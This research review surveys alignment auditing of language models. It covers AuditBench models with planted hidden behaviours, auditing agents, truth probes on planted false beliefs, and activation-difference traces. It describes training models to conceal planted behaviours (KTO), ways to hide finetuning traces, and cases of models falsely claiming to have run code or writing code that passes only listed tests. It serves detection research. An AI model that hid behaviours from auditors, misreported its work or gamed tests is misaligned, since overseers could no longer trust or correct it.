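Three of the four teams in the original game found the hidden objective. A team that has learned the answer can't play again, so *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the humans with an automated investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game 13% of the time, and often failed because it stuck with an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

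Shenoy and colleagues tried to make the model report on itself. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one base model. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that they could add to any copy to make it describe its own behaviour. If M is the base model, Δᵢ the change that planted behaviour i, and A the adapter, training chooses A to minimise the average of

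−log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

where x is a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y is a correct description of behaviour i. The team then added the adapter to the rebuilt reward-model exploiter and asked 100 general questions. It admitted to 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. It never said that it was trying to score well with a reward model. An auditor would have had a list of odd habits and still have had to work out what connected them.

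### AuditBench

Testing a single model can't show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

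The team planted each behaviour in two ways. "Transcript" models learned from 3,000 conversations in which another model acted out the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. "Document" models learned from 40,000 generated documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Although these documents only described the behaviour, the models showed it when told they were PRISM-4.

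Many of these models confessed when asked. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that transcript models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document models on 51%. They collected confessions and had another model rewrite them to reveal nothing. They then trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained the other half with KTO, a method that also penalises the original confessions, and this made those models harder to expose.

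The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then submitted at most ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A second model judged whether any of the ten captured it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with PRISM-4 and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it also had one of these:

- Prefilling: the agent writes the beginning of PRISM-4's reply and the model has to continue from there.
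- User sampling: the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's.
- Text completion: the model continues a piece of raw text, outside any conversation.
- Petri, an auditing program that had already put the model through a range of scenarios. The agent could read the 50 conversations that Petri's judge scored as most concerning or bizarre.
- White-box tools: sparse autoencoder features, activation explainers, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. The logit lens reads a middle layer's activations as if they were the final layer's, to show which word the model is leaning towards.

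The agent also had "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion, in which another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and ran them all. The agent could give that model a hint to guide the prompts.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
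| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Prefilling, user sampling and text completion added nothing when the agent wrote its own prompts, but they added 16 to 23 percentage points when another model wrote the prompts in bulk.

These averages combine very different results for the two ways of planting a behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document models that had learned to conceal by imitation, and on 82.6% with those trained by KTO. The four groups of models are the same size, so the method's average success rate on transcript models must have been about 31%. The document models learned their behaviour from raw text, which may be why having them continue raw text brings it out.

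White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document models trained by imitation. They made almost no difference on the matching transcript models, and on KTO-trained models the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 points lower with them than with chat alone. In its agenda, AISI raises the possibility that training a model for secrecy might make white-box methods more effective as a side effect. The AuditBench results don't support this, though AISI had reinforcement learning in mind rather than KTO. On KTO-trained transcript models, the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

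Shenoy and colleagues gave the same investigator their adapter and reported a 59% success rate, against 53% for the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected and retrained some of their models, and the best tool in their current results reaches 58%. The adapter's lead may therefore be smaller than reported.

A failed audit counts against the tool only if the model shows the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) checked this for 13 smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed. Those that failed included the models meant to show flattery, deference to users and loyalty to Russia. The success rates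 above come from the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama, but this is a less demanding test than the one applied to the Qwen models.

### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they measured it by testing each tool both with and without the agent. In one test without the agent, a judge that had been told the hidden behaviour read the tool's output and decided whether it would lead an auditor towards that behaviour.

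Results with sparse autoencoders illustrate the gap. The team ran each model on 50 general prompts, recorded the 50 most active features at every token, and used a language model to filter out those about grammar or formatting. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent named this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the features. Features about AI governance and regulation kept appearing, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed. An activation explainer led to 14 successes in 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion led to 15 each.

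With another model, the features were just as relevant but did not help the agent. When given programming problems that have no solution, this model writes code that passes only the listed tests and presents it as a full answer. One of its active features concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tried an impossible problem. Across all the models, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit.

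The agent often made little use of its tools. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent could prefill the model's replies, it tended to start them with words the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools misled the agent. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated them. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. With the summaries, it found one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

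Claude Haiku 4.5 was not the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Part of it is likely to remain, because the judge was given the behaviour and only had to recognise evidence for it, while the agent had to form that hypothesis itself.

### What the auditor knows before starting

Even the agent had a lot of help from its instructions, which told it that someone had deliberately planted a behaviour and that it should keep looking. They also told it what to ignore, including garbled text, reactions to standard jailbreaks, and "standard capability limitations". An ordinary false belief would probably fall under the last of these, so reporting one would go against the instructions.

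*Distill to Detect* (2026) describes a search with an even narrower target. The researchers planted in a model a preference for something specific, such as owls or Fanta, and told auditors to look for a preference without saying what for. Auditors received credit only if they named what the model preferred, not if they just reported that it "seems biased."

In these games, the fault exists, is narrow enough to describe in a sentence, recurs whenever the right prompt is used, and is recognizable as a fault to anyone who reads the description. An ordinary mistake in a world model only partly meets these conditions.

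Any large model surely has some false beliefs, so an auditor who looks for one will find it. It is harder to know which beliefs matter and when to stop looking. An AuditBench agent could submit nine wrong guesses alongside the right one without penalty. A real model has no answer key, so someone has to investigate all ten.

A stored false belief, such as that bread bakes at 400 °C, is as easy to state as a preference, such as a fondness for owls. But a planted behaviour is also narrow inside the network. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that finetuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. This may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults arose more diffusely.

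For each of two AuditBench behaviours, Shenoy and colleagues trained a new adapter starting from a model that already had the behaviour, so it was part of the base model rather than a recent change. The models reported the behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours were added after the adapter's training. Both behaviours were still planted, so the result only suggests what would happen with a mistake from a model's original training.

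When an AI's world model lacks a variable, auditors have no false belief to state and no feature that looks out of place, so the flaw is not narrow in either sense.

Sheshadri and colleagues found one fault that they had not planted. They had a model search 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for anything odd apart from the planted behaviour. In 20.3% of them, PRISM-4 finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message too. Nearly all of these transcripts came from KTO-trained models. This happened because about 11% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly used a user's message as the reply to imitate. After the team corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate on a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6% in the worst affected model.

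An audit caught this fault, which was unintended and involved no deception. It occurred in a fifth of the conversations. The other oddities the reader flagged appeared less than 1% of the time when the team tried to reproduce them, and the team set them aside as probable sampling flukes.

A stored false belief should recur, like the data error, if the auditor raises the right subject. A misreading of the situation, such as confusing two ovens' sensors, may happen only once, and an auditor who saw it might dismiss it as a fluke.

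Kane and colleagues have a way to look for a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. They take examples of the suspected behaviour and train the model on them, but allow only a small fraction p of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up more easily. If e is a judge's score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training, they compute

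R = e(training a fraction p) / e(training all of the weights)

The first test of the method used five small models that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody was checking. Ten standard attempts to extract a confession failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. Training 5% of the weights distinguished each model from its control.

Kane and colleagues also tested a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. Only a large search had found prompts that bring this out. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. But an auditor must already suspect the behaviour and write hundreds of examples of it, which for a false belief would mean guessing the mistake first. Kane and colleagues did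 not test whether a model also learns faster from statements of something it wrongly believes.

An auditor can tell without looking anything up that an assistant shouldn't write the user's messages or secretly favour a government. The features that exposed the bias on AI regulation were just as easy to interpret, because that topic was irrelevant to the general prompts on which they appeared. But a feature for "oven temperature" would be active whether the agent had the temperature right or wrong, so the auditor would still have to measure the temperature.

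### Invented citations

One AuditBench behaviour does consist of false content. The model makes up sources when asked for them on AI safety. The published text doesn't give separate success rates for this behaviour, but the behaviour can still be compared with the same fault in ordinary models.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked more than 220,000 web addresses that language models and research agents cited as sources. Between 3% and 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and had probably never existed. The rate was higher for research agents than for models with a search tool.

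The planted fault is much more concentrated. It is confined to one subject, and it appeared in more than half of the replies to trigger prompts in the Qwen version that Kane and colleagues checked. Counts of replies and addresses aren't directly comparable, but an auditor who asked that model for a few sources on AI safety would probably notice the fault right away. With an ordinary model, the auditor might check ten addresses and find nothing wrong.

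Checking references also takes the most effort. A made-up reference looks like a real one, and the AuditBench agent had no tool for looking references up, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. Rao and colleagues could check against the archive. Kane and colleagues avoided the problem by putting the correct record of a paper in the prompt and testing whether the model added a wrong author. In one case, Sheshadri and colleagues could tell without a record that their models had invented an answer, because the models sometimes gave a specific parameter count for PRISM-4, which doesn't exist.

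None of these checks shows whether the model believed what it wrote. This doesn't matter for an audit that only has to find the fault. In one respect, a sincere mistake is easier to find than a planted behaviour, because no one has trained the model to hide it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, audited models that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two benign models. An agent that is wrong about the oven should reveal its error at least as readily. It will answer "180 °C" to anyone who asks, so an auditor doesn't need to prefill its replies or persuade it to drop its role.

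## What truth probes say about sincerely held false beliefs

If the bakery agent believes its oven is at 180 °C when it is really at 220 °C, a working truth probe should classify "The oven is at 180 °C" as true.

Researchers have tested truth probes on models they trained to believe particular falsehoods. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether tools for catching lies can also catch mistakes.

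### Building a truth probe with and without labels

Many truth probes are logistic regressions, like most deception probes, but they are trained on labels for whether each statement is true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained theirs on activations at the last token of each of 800 true and 800 false statements from a dataset by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark.

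These labels record whether each statement is true. They also match the model's beliefs, but only because a capable model is right about nearly all simple statements. If the model were wrong about 2% of the 1,600 statements, labelling by belief instead of fact would change 32 labels, so both sets would give almost the same probe. A good score on such data can't show whether the probe will track truth or belief when they differ.

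Collin Burns and colleagues avoided labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers write out each yes/no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". A linear probe turns the activations for the two versions into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻. Training then minimises the average over all questions of

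(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term gives that probe a loss of 0.25 on every question. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and one that outputs 1 and 0 has a loss of zero. But outputs of 0 and 1 also have a loss of zero, so somebody still has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

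The formula has no term for truth or for what the model believes, so a probe that only detects whether the answer was "Yes" or "No" would get a perfect score. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two groups of activations separately, which removes the average difference between them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge either.

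The method also cannot correct the model. A model that is wrongly certain the oven is at 180 °C will assign a high probability to that claim and a low one to its negation, which is what the formula rewards.

### When a model counts as believing something

Researchers who train these probes don't all use the same working definition of belief. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) extend the idea behind contrast-consistent search by proposing to look for functions of the activations that obey the laws of probability over many related claims. For example, the probability of "warm or rainy" should equal that of "warm" plus that of "rainy", minus that of "warm and rainy". If the best available probes badly violate such rules, the model may have no belief about the weather, or the probes may have missed it. Hess and Levine suspect that a model's beliefs,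 when it has any, come from internal heuristics that sometimes conflict.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use a broader definition, in which a belief is deep if the model applies it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents things it really knows. Sturgeon and colleagues also combine probe scores with behaviour. They use "belief" as shorthand, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", and do not claim that a model literally has beliefs.

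Under definitions like these, belief comes in degrees, and a model can show one sign of it without another. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The model used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Three ways to plant a falsehood

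Slocum and colleagues studied which methods make a model believe a false fact and which only make it repeat one. They planted 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and divided them into four classes by how strongly they conflicted with the model's existing knowledge.

| Class | Example | Conflict with the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None in the training data |
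| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event, but is conceivable |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

For each falsehood, the team wrote a description of several paragraphs, with background and consequences, of a world in which it is true. They then tried to plant it in three ways:

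- Prompting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the team used the one that worked best.
- Direct editing. A method called AlphaEdit changes the weights that link a subject to a fact about it, such as cake baking to 350 °F. The team split each description into short claims of this kind and edited them in.
- Synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents that took the falsehood for granted, including academic papers, news articles and textbooks. The team trained Llama on them together with 40,000 ordinary web documents, so that it wouldn't bring up the planted fact all the time.

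Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the team asked the model about the fact directly, but much less well when the model had to apply the fact elsewhere.

One of the falsehoods was that cakes usually bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test how widely the model applied this belief, the team asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. On tests like these, both prompting and synthetic documents made the model act on most of the planted falsehoods, though less reliably on egregious ones. Direct editing mostly failed, often planting one consequence of a falsehood without the others.

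Both methods had succeeded, but beliefs planted by training on documents withstood pressure better than those planted by prompting. The team told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. A model prompted to believe that Kansas voters had removed abortion protections from their constitution in 2022 then answered, correctly, that the voters had rejected the amendment. A model trained on documents about the same false result repeated it, including the 52–48 margin. Models trained on documents also kept most of their planted beliefs through a four-turn debate with another model, although egregious falsehoods held up less well.

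Longer reasoning made little difference. The team trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the falsehoods and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F but still ended with 450 °F.

The best evidence that these beliefs were sincere comes from comparing the trained model with one that was only pretending. The team instructed an ordinary Llama model to pretend that a falsehood was true, and it did so convincingly in most tests. They then put both models in situations where the false answer would cause harm. The pretending model gave that answer much less often than the trained one on subtle facts and on events before the cutoff. The trained model was presumably just as averse to causing harm, but it did not know that its answer would cause any.

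### What the probes found

The team then trained truth probes on layer 35 of the edited 70B models, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They applied the probes to questions that each had a planted answer and an original answer. They counted a planted belief only if the probe classified the planted answer as true and the original as false.

By this measure, synthetic documents implanted most of the falsehoods and failed mainly on the most egregious. A lie detector built on these probes would therefore classify the model's recommendation of 450 °F as honest and the correct answer as a lie.

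Prompting also scored well on the probe, even though the prompted models gave up their claims when challenged. A reading of "true" therefore didn't show how firmly a model held a claim, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the probe as a test of belief. The probe may have picked up a belief that lasted only until it was challenged, or something else, such as what the model took the conversation to require.

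Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to see whether any single direction in the activations could separate the planted falsehoods from real knowledge. They trained 20 falsehoods and 20 true facts into one model and added 20 topics that they had not trained it on. They trained a linear probe to tell true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. They included the planted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising anything learned from synthetic documents.

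These probes detected most of the planted falsehoods. They missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. For the falsehoods they missed, the team found no direction that distinguished them from the model's genuine knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues warn that the probes may have caught some facts without the model secretly disbelieving them, because training on synthetic documents can leave traces unrelated to doubt. When they used a sparse autoencoder to break such a probe into features, some features responded to false geography and conspiracy theories, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal and unsurprising. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have partly detected this difference in style.

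### Why a faithful probe repeats the mistake

A truth probe is meant to detect what the model believes. The better it does this, the more reliably it will classify a false statement as true when the model believes it. More training data or a better choice of layer wouldn't prevent these errors, because the probe would already be reading the belief correctly.

The stricter probes flagged falsehoods that the model acted on, which seems to avoid this problem, but the team knew which facts were false and supplied the labels. The probes then had to generalize to a new topic, and they worked best on claims that conflict with the rest of the model's knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law has also been trained on a great deal of ordinary physics, and a probe may still be able to detect some of that knowledge. But the model's training data contains nothing that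 contradicts an invented event from after its cutoff, so a probe trained on labels from other topics would have no way to identify what really happened.

For some ordinary mistakes, the model probably also contains the correct answer, and for others it probably doesn't. A model may repeat a popular misconception even though its training data also included the correction, and a probe trained on outside labels might then recover the correct answer. If the mistake came from a gap in the training data or from a broken sensor, the model would contain no correct answer to recover. Slocum and colleagues tested only planted facts. A mistake from the original training would lack the traces that synthetic documents leave, so it might be harder to detect.

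A truth probe could still help a baker whose thermometer reads 220 °C, showing that the agent's answer of 180 °C is wrong. If the probe shows that the agent represents 180 as true, the answer was a sincere error and she should look for a faulty sensor, whereas if the agent represents 220 as true, it lied.

### The model's belief or common opinion

All of this assumes that the probe detects the model's own belief, but it may instead detect what people usually say. Most people would accept most of the true statements in a training set, so a probe could learn to detect either truth or popular acceptance and score equally well.

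Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a general version of this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. If thieves tampered with a camera, the AI might know that the diamond was gone even though the picture looked normal. The developers want a "reporter" that answers questions using the AI's internal knowledge, and they train it on cases where people can tell what happened. The reporter might learn to translate what the AI knows, or it might learn to predict what a person looking at the pictures would say. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever people are right, so the training can't favour the first. They disagree when the pictures mislead people, which is when the developers need the reporter.

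Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised a similar objection to real probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested a supervised probe and contrast-consistent search, and neither generalized reliably to simple negated statements. They also argued that better experiments alone wouldn't solve the problem, because properties other than truth can satisfy the same training conditions. For example, "most people believe this" is usually true of either a claim or its negation but not both, so it would fit the consistency formula well.

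If a probe follows common opinion, it will mislead researchers about flawed world models. It would classify the agent's learned belief that bread bakes at 400 °C as false, because hardly anyone else holds it. A researcher might wrongly count this as a success, since the belief is false, or wrongly conclude that the agent knows better and is lying. The probe would also accept any misconception the model shares with the public, and reject a true discovery that the model had made and people had not.

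The planted facts are some evidence against this reading, but they don't rule it out. Most people say that cakes bake at 350 °F, yet the probes classified planted facts that contradict common opinion as true. However, synthetic document finetuning trains a model on thousands of texts in which people treat the planted fact as common knowledge. This could have changed how the model represents common opinion as well as how it represents baking, so the result fits either account.

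Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. However, they found that, within false statements, the direction separating claims a historical character would have accepted from claims the character would have rejected was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The probe was therefore not simply detecting what the character would say, though it might still be detecting what most people say.

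### Playing Darwin

A model playing a character makes many false statements that it may not believe. Sturgeon and colleagues used role-play to compare models' statements with probe readings. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote false claims that the character would have accepted, for example that light travels through the ether, and false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

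They put the probe scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also tested behaviour, by challenging the model after it had made a claim and by asking questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table compares three kinds of training on Llama:

| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
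|---|---|---|---|
| Light training on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training to adopt a character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow training that makes a model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lightly trained model spoke like Darwin but did not adopt his beliefs about physics. When challenged, it often withdrew the claim while staying in character. Prompting also changed what the models said but barely changed the probe readings.

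The last row concerns models trained on narrow harmful material, mainly bad medical advice, which made them misbehave much more widely. The probe figure is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The training shifted the probes' scores for these claims towards "true" more than any role-play did. If the probes track belief, the models acquired this flaw in their world model as a side effect of training on something else, so it resembles an ordinary mistake more than a planted fact does.

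Probe scores correlated only weakly with behaviour, at 0.21. The lightly trained models defended a claim about 7% of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation below the average, and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above.

### Probe readings that flip during a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much larger shifts from context alone. The team read Gemma 3 27B's activations at the "Yes" or "No" of an answer. In a first experiment, they told the model that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's readings reversed too, so it classified false answers as true. It had apparently learned to detect the answer that the situation called for. The team then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, and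 the new probe's readings no longer reversed on opposite day.

Even the improved probe failed in longer conversations. The team replayed one conversation in which a model claims to be conscious, and another in which it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's answers changed as well. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero, while it still got 95% of the general questions right.

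Lampinen and colleagues think role-play describes this better than a model talking itself into a false belief. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the probe readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers undid much of the shift. Beliefs that reverse this easily would do little to explain what a model does next.

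Probes trained by contrast-consistent search did worse. Of 100 such probes, the team kept the 70 that classified general questions with at least 90% accuracy outside a conversation. After a long conversation, many of these 70 did worse than chance even on general questions.

These results are hard to reconcile with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that playing a character barely changes the readings. The teams used different models and read the activations in different places. How openly the context is presented as fiction may also matter. The readings hardly changed when Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which the assistant writes a requested science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A prompt to play Darwin may have as little effect as that story, while a conversation in which the model has already been speaking as a god may have more. Nobody has tested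 this by applying the same probe to both kinds of context.

A probe reading taken in the middle of a conversation may reflect a lasting mistake in the world model or only the role the model is currently playing. Asking the same question in a fresh conversation would help to distinguish the two. It would not help if the mistake is about the present situation, such as which oven a sensor belongs to, because a fresh conversation would remove that mistake along with the role.

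### False facts placed in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to build a model that would believe any false fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many falsehoods, with each document preceded by the false fact it assumed. They then gave the model new falsehoods and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning that they came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When challenged, the model gave up these facts more readily than models trained on each fact separately.

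They used a "Jacobian lens", a refinement of the logit lens that translates a middle layer's activations into words. They measured how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model processed an answer based on the planted fact. In the original model, these words came up far more than when the prompt contained no such fact, so the model seems to have recognised that the fact was false even while reading text that treated it as true. This differs from what Slocum and colleagues found with prompted facts on the 70B model, though they used more persuasive prompts and a different tool.

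In the specially trained model, the words of doubt nearly disappeared. They were also rare in models trained on documents about a single fact, no more common than when a model honestly states something true, although these models still recognised other falsehoods. A model that sincerely believes a falsehood therefore shows no more internal sign of doubt than one that is right. Because the lens needs no true or false labels, this finding gives the truth-probe result partly independent support.

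Sutradhar and Roger are cautious about calling the result belief. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, but it may only have taught the model not to mention the source. For facts about the model's own situation, they measured only how its behaviour changed and did not claim that the model believed those facts.

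## Audit tools applied to planted false beliefs

A truth probe can only test a statement that someone has already written. A researcher would have to think of asking about cakes to discover that a model has the false belief that they bake at 450 °F. Open-ended audit tools could suggest what to test by showing what is unusual about a model before anyone has a hypothesis.

Researchers have tried two kinds of tool on models with planted false facts. One compares the model's activations with those of an earlier version. The other is an activation explainer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

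### Subtracting the earlier model

If finetuning planted the belief and the developer kept the previous model, an auditor can examine just what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this without using any text about the subject of the belief:

1. They ran both models on the openings of 10,000 web documents and recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
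2. At each of the five positions j, they subtracted the earlier model's activation from the finetuned model's and averaged over the documents: δⱼ = average of (h_after − h_before). Differences that vary from document to document tend to cancel, leaving a shift that the finetuned model adds whatever it reads.
3. They turned δ into words with a method called Patchscope. The model receives a prompt that repeats words, such as "oven → oven, chair → chair, ?", with a scaled copy of δ in place of the activation at the question mark. The words it then finds most probable indicate what δ stands for.
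4. They also steered the finetuned model with δ while it answered 20 ordinary requests, as strongly as they could without the text falling apart.

One of the models was a 1-billion-parameter Gemma trained on false facts about baking. The team steered it with δ and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it wrote "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". The Patchscope words included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science".

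The team tested 33 finetuned models. In 20 of them, the team had planted one of five sets of false facts, using four base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The false facts covered subjects including cake baking, the Kansas abortion vote and an FDA approval. The other 13 models had been trained to give harmful advice, express a love of cats or hide a secret word.

An investigator agent running on GPT-5 received the words and the steered answers, and could send both models a limited number of prompts. Its instructions included the fact that finetuning had taken place but no hint of the subject. A second model graded the agent's description of the finetuning from 1 to 5.

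| Investigator | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, no prompts | 82% of models | 24% |
| Traces, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No traces, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

These percentages cover all 33 models. For a false-fact model, a grade of 2 means only that the investigator named the subject, such as cake baking. Higher grades required it to identify specific planted claims, such as the 450-degree oven. The investigator described the Gemma model as finetuned on technical cooking instruction and professional dessert recipes, and received a 3.

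An auditor can therefore use the traces to decide where to look, which is much of the difficulty when working without a hint. The traces don't show that what the model learned is false, since a model finetuned on thousands of accurate documents about baking would presumably have a baking trace too.

### Hiding the trace in ordinary text

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so a model could predict them better by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they removed the shift while the model was reading. If P is the projection onto δ and I is the identity matrix, they replaced the finetuned activation with

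P·h_before + (I − P)·h_after

which takes the part along δ from the earlier model and leaves the rest alone. All three models in this test then got worse at predicting their finetuning documents. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the shift was overfitting. The Gemma model got slightly worse, but about as much as when the team replaced unrelated directions.

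If uniform documents cause the trace, adding varied ones should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters by adding up to 80,000 ordinary web documents to a fixed set of 40,000 false ones. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false ones substantially reduced the trace. With equal numbers, no investigator scored above 2 on average. With two ordinary documents for each false one, steering barely increased the similarity between the models' answers and the false documents.

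The extra text also weakened the beliefs, considerably in Llama 3.2 1B but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. So a model can keep much of a false belief after most of its trace is gone. Slocum and colleagues also mixed in one ordinary document for each false one. If the result for small models carries over, this method would find little in their 70B models.

### An ordinary mistake has no "before"

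Suppose the bakery agent learned during pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, that bread bakes at 400 °C. Before pretraining, the network had random weights and no knowledge to compare with the finished model's. A copy saved halfway through would differ from the finished model on nearly every subject, and it might already hold the false belief.

The comparison also works with an earlier version of the model than the one immediately before the false belief was added. When Minder and colleagues subtracted the pretrained model instead of the chat model, so that the difference included all of the chat training, the investigator did about as well. But this worked because the false documents came last and were all alike. The team found little or no readable trace of the broad chat training itself. Mixing in two unrelated documents for each false one was enough to hide most of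 the trace, and in pretraining, a few wrong pages about bread are mixed with far more unrelated text than that.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is even less useful for detecting when the model misreads its current situation. For example, an agent may confuse the sensors of two ovens without any change to its weights, and its predecessor might confuse them too.

### Training a model to describe activations

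An activation explainer can work on a single model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer questions about its activations. The oracle receives a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?" together with some placeholder tokens, one for each activation v that the researchers want to read. At an early layer, they add v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

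h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The added vector has the direction of v and the length of h, so activations of any size have a similar effect.

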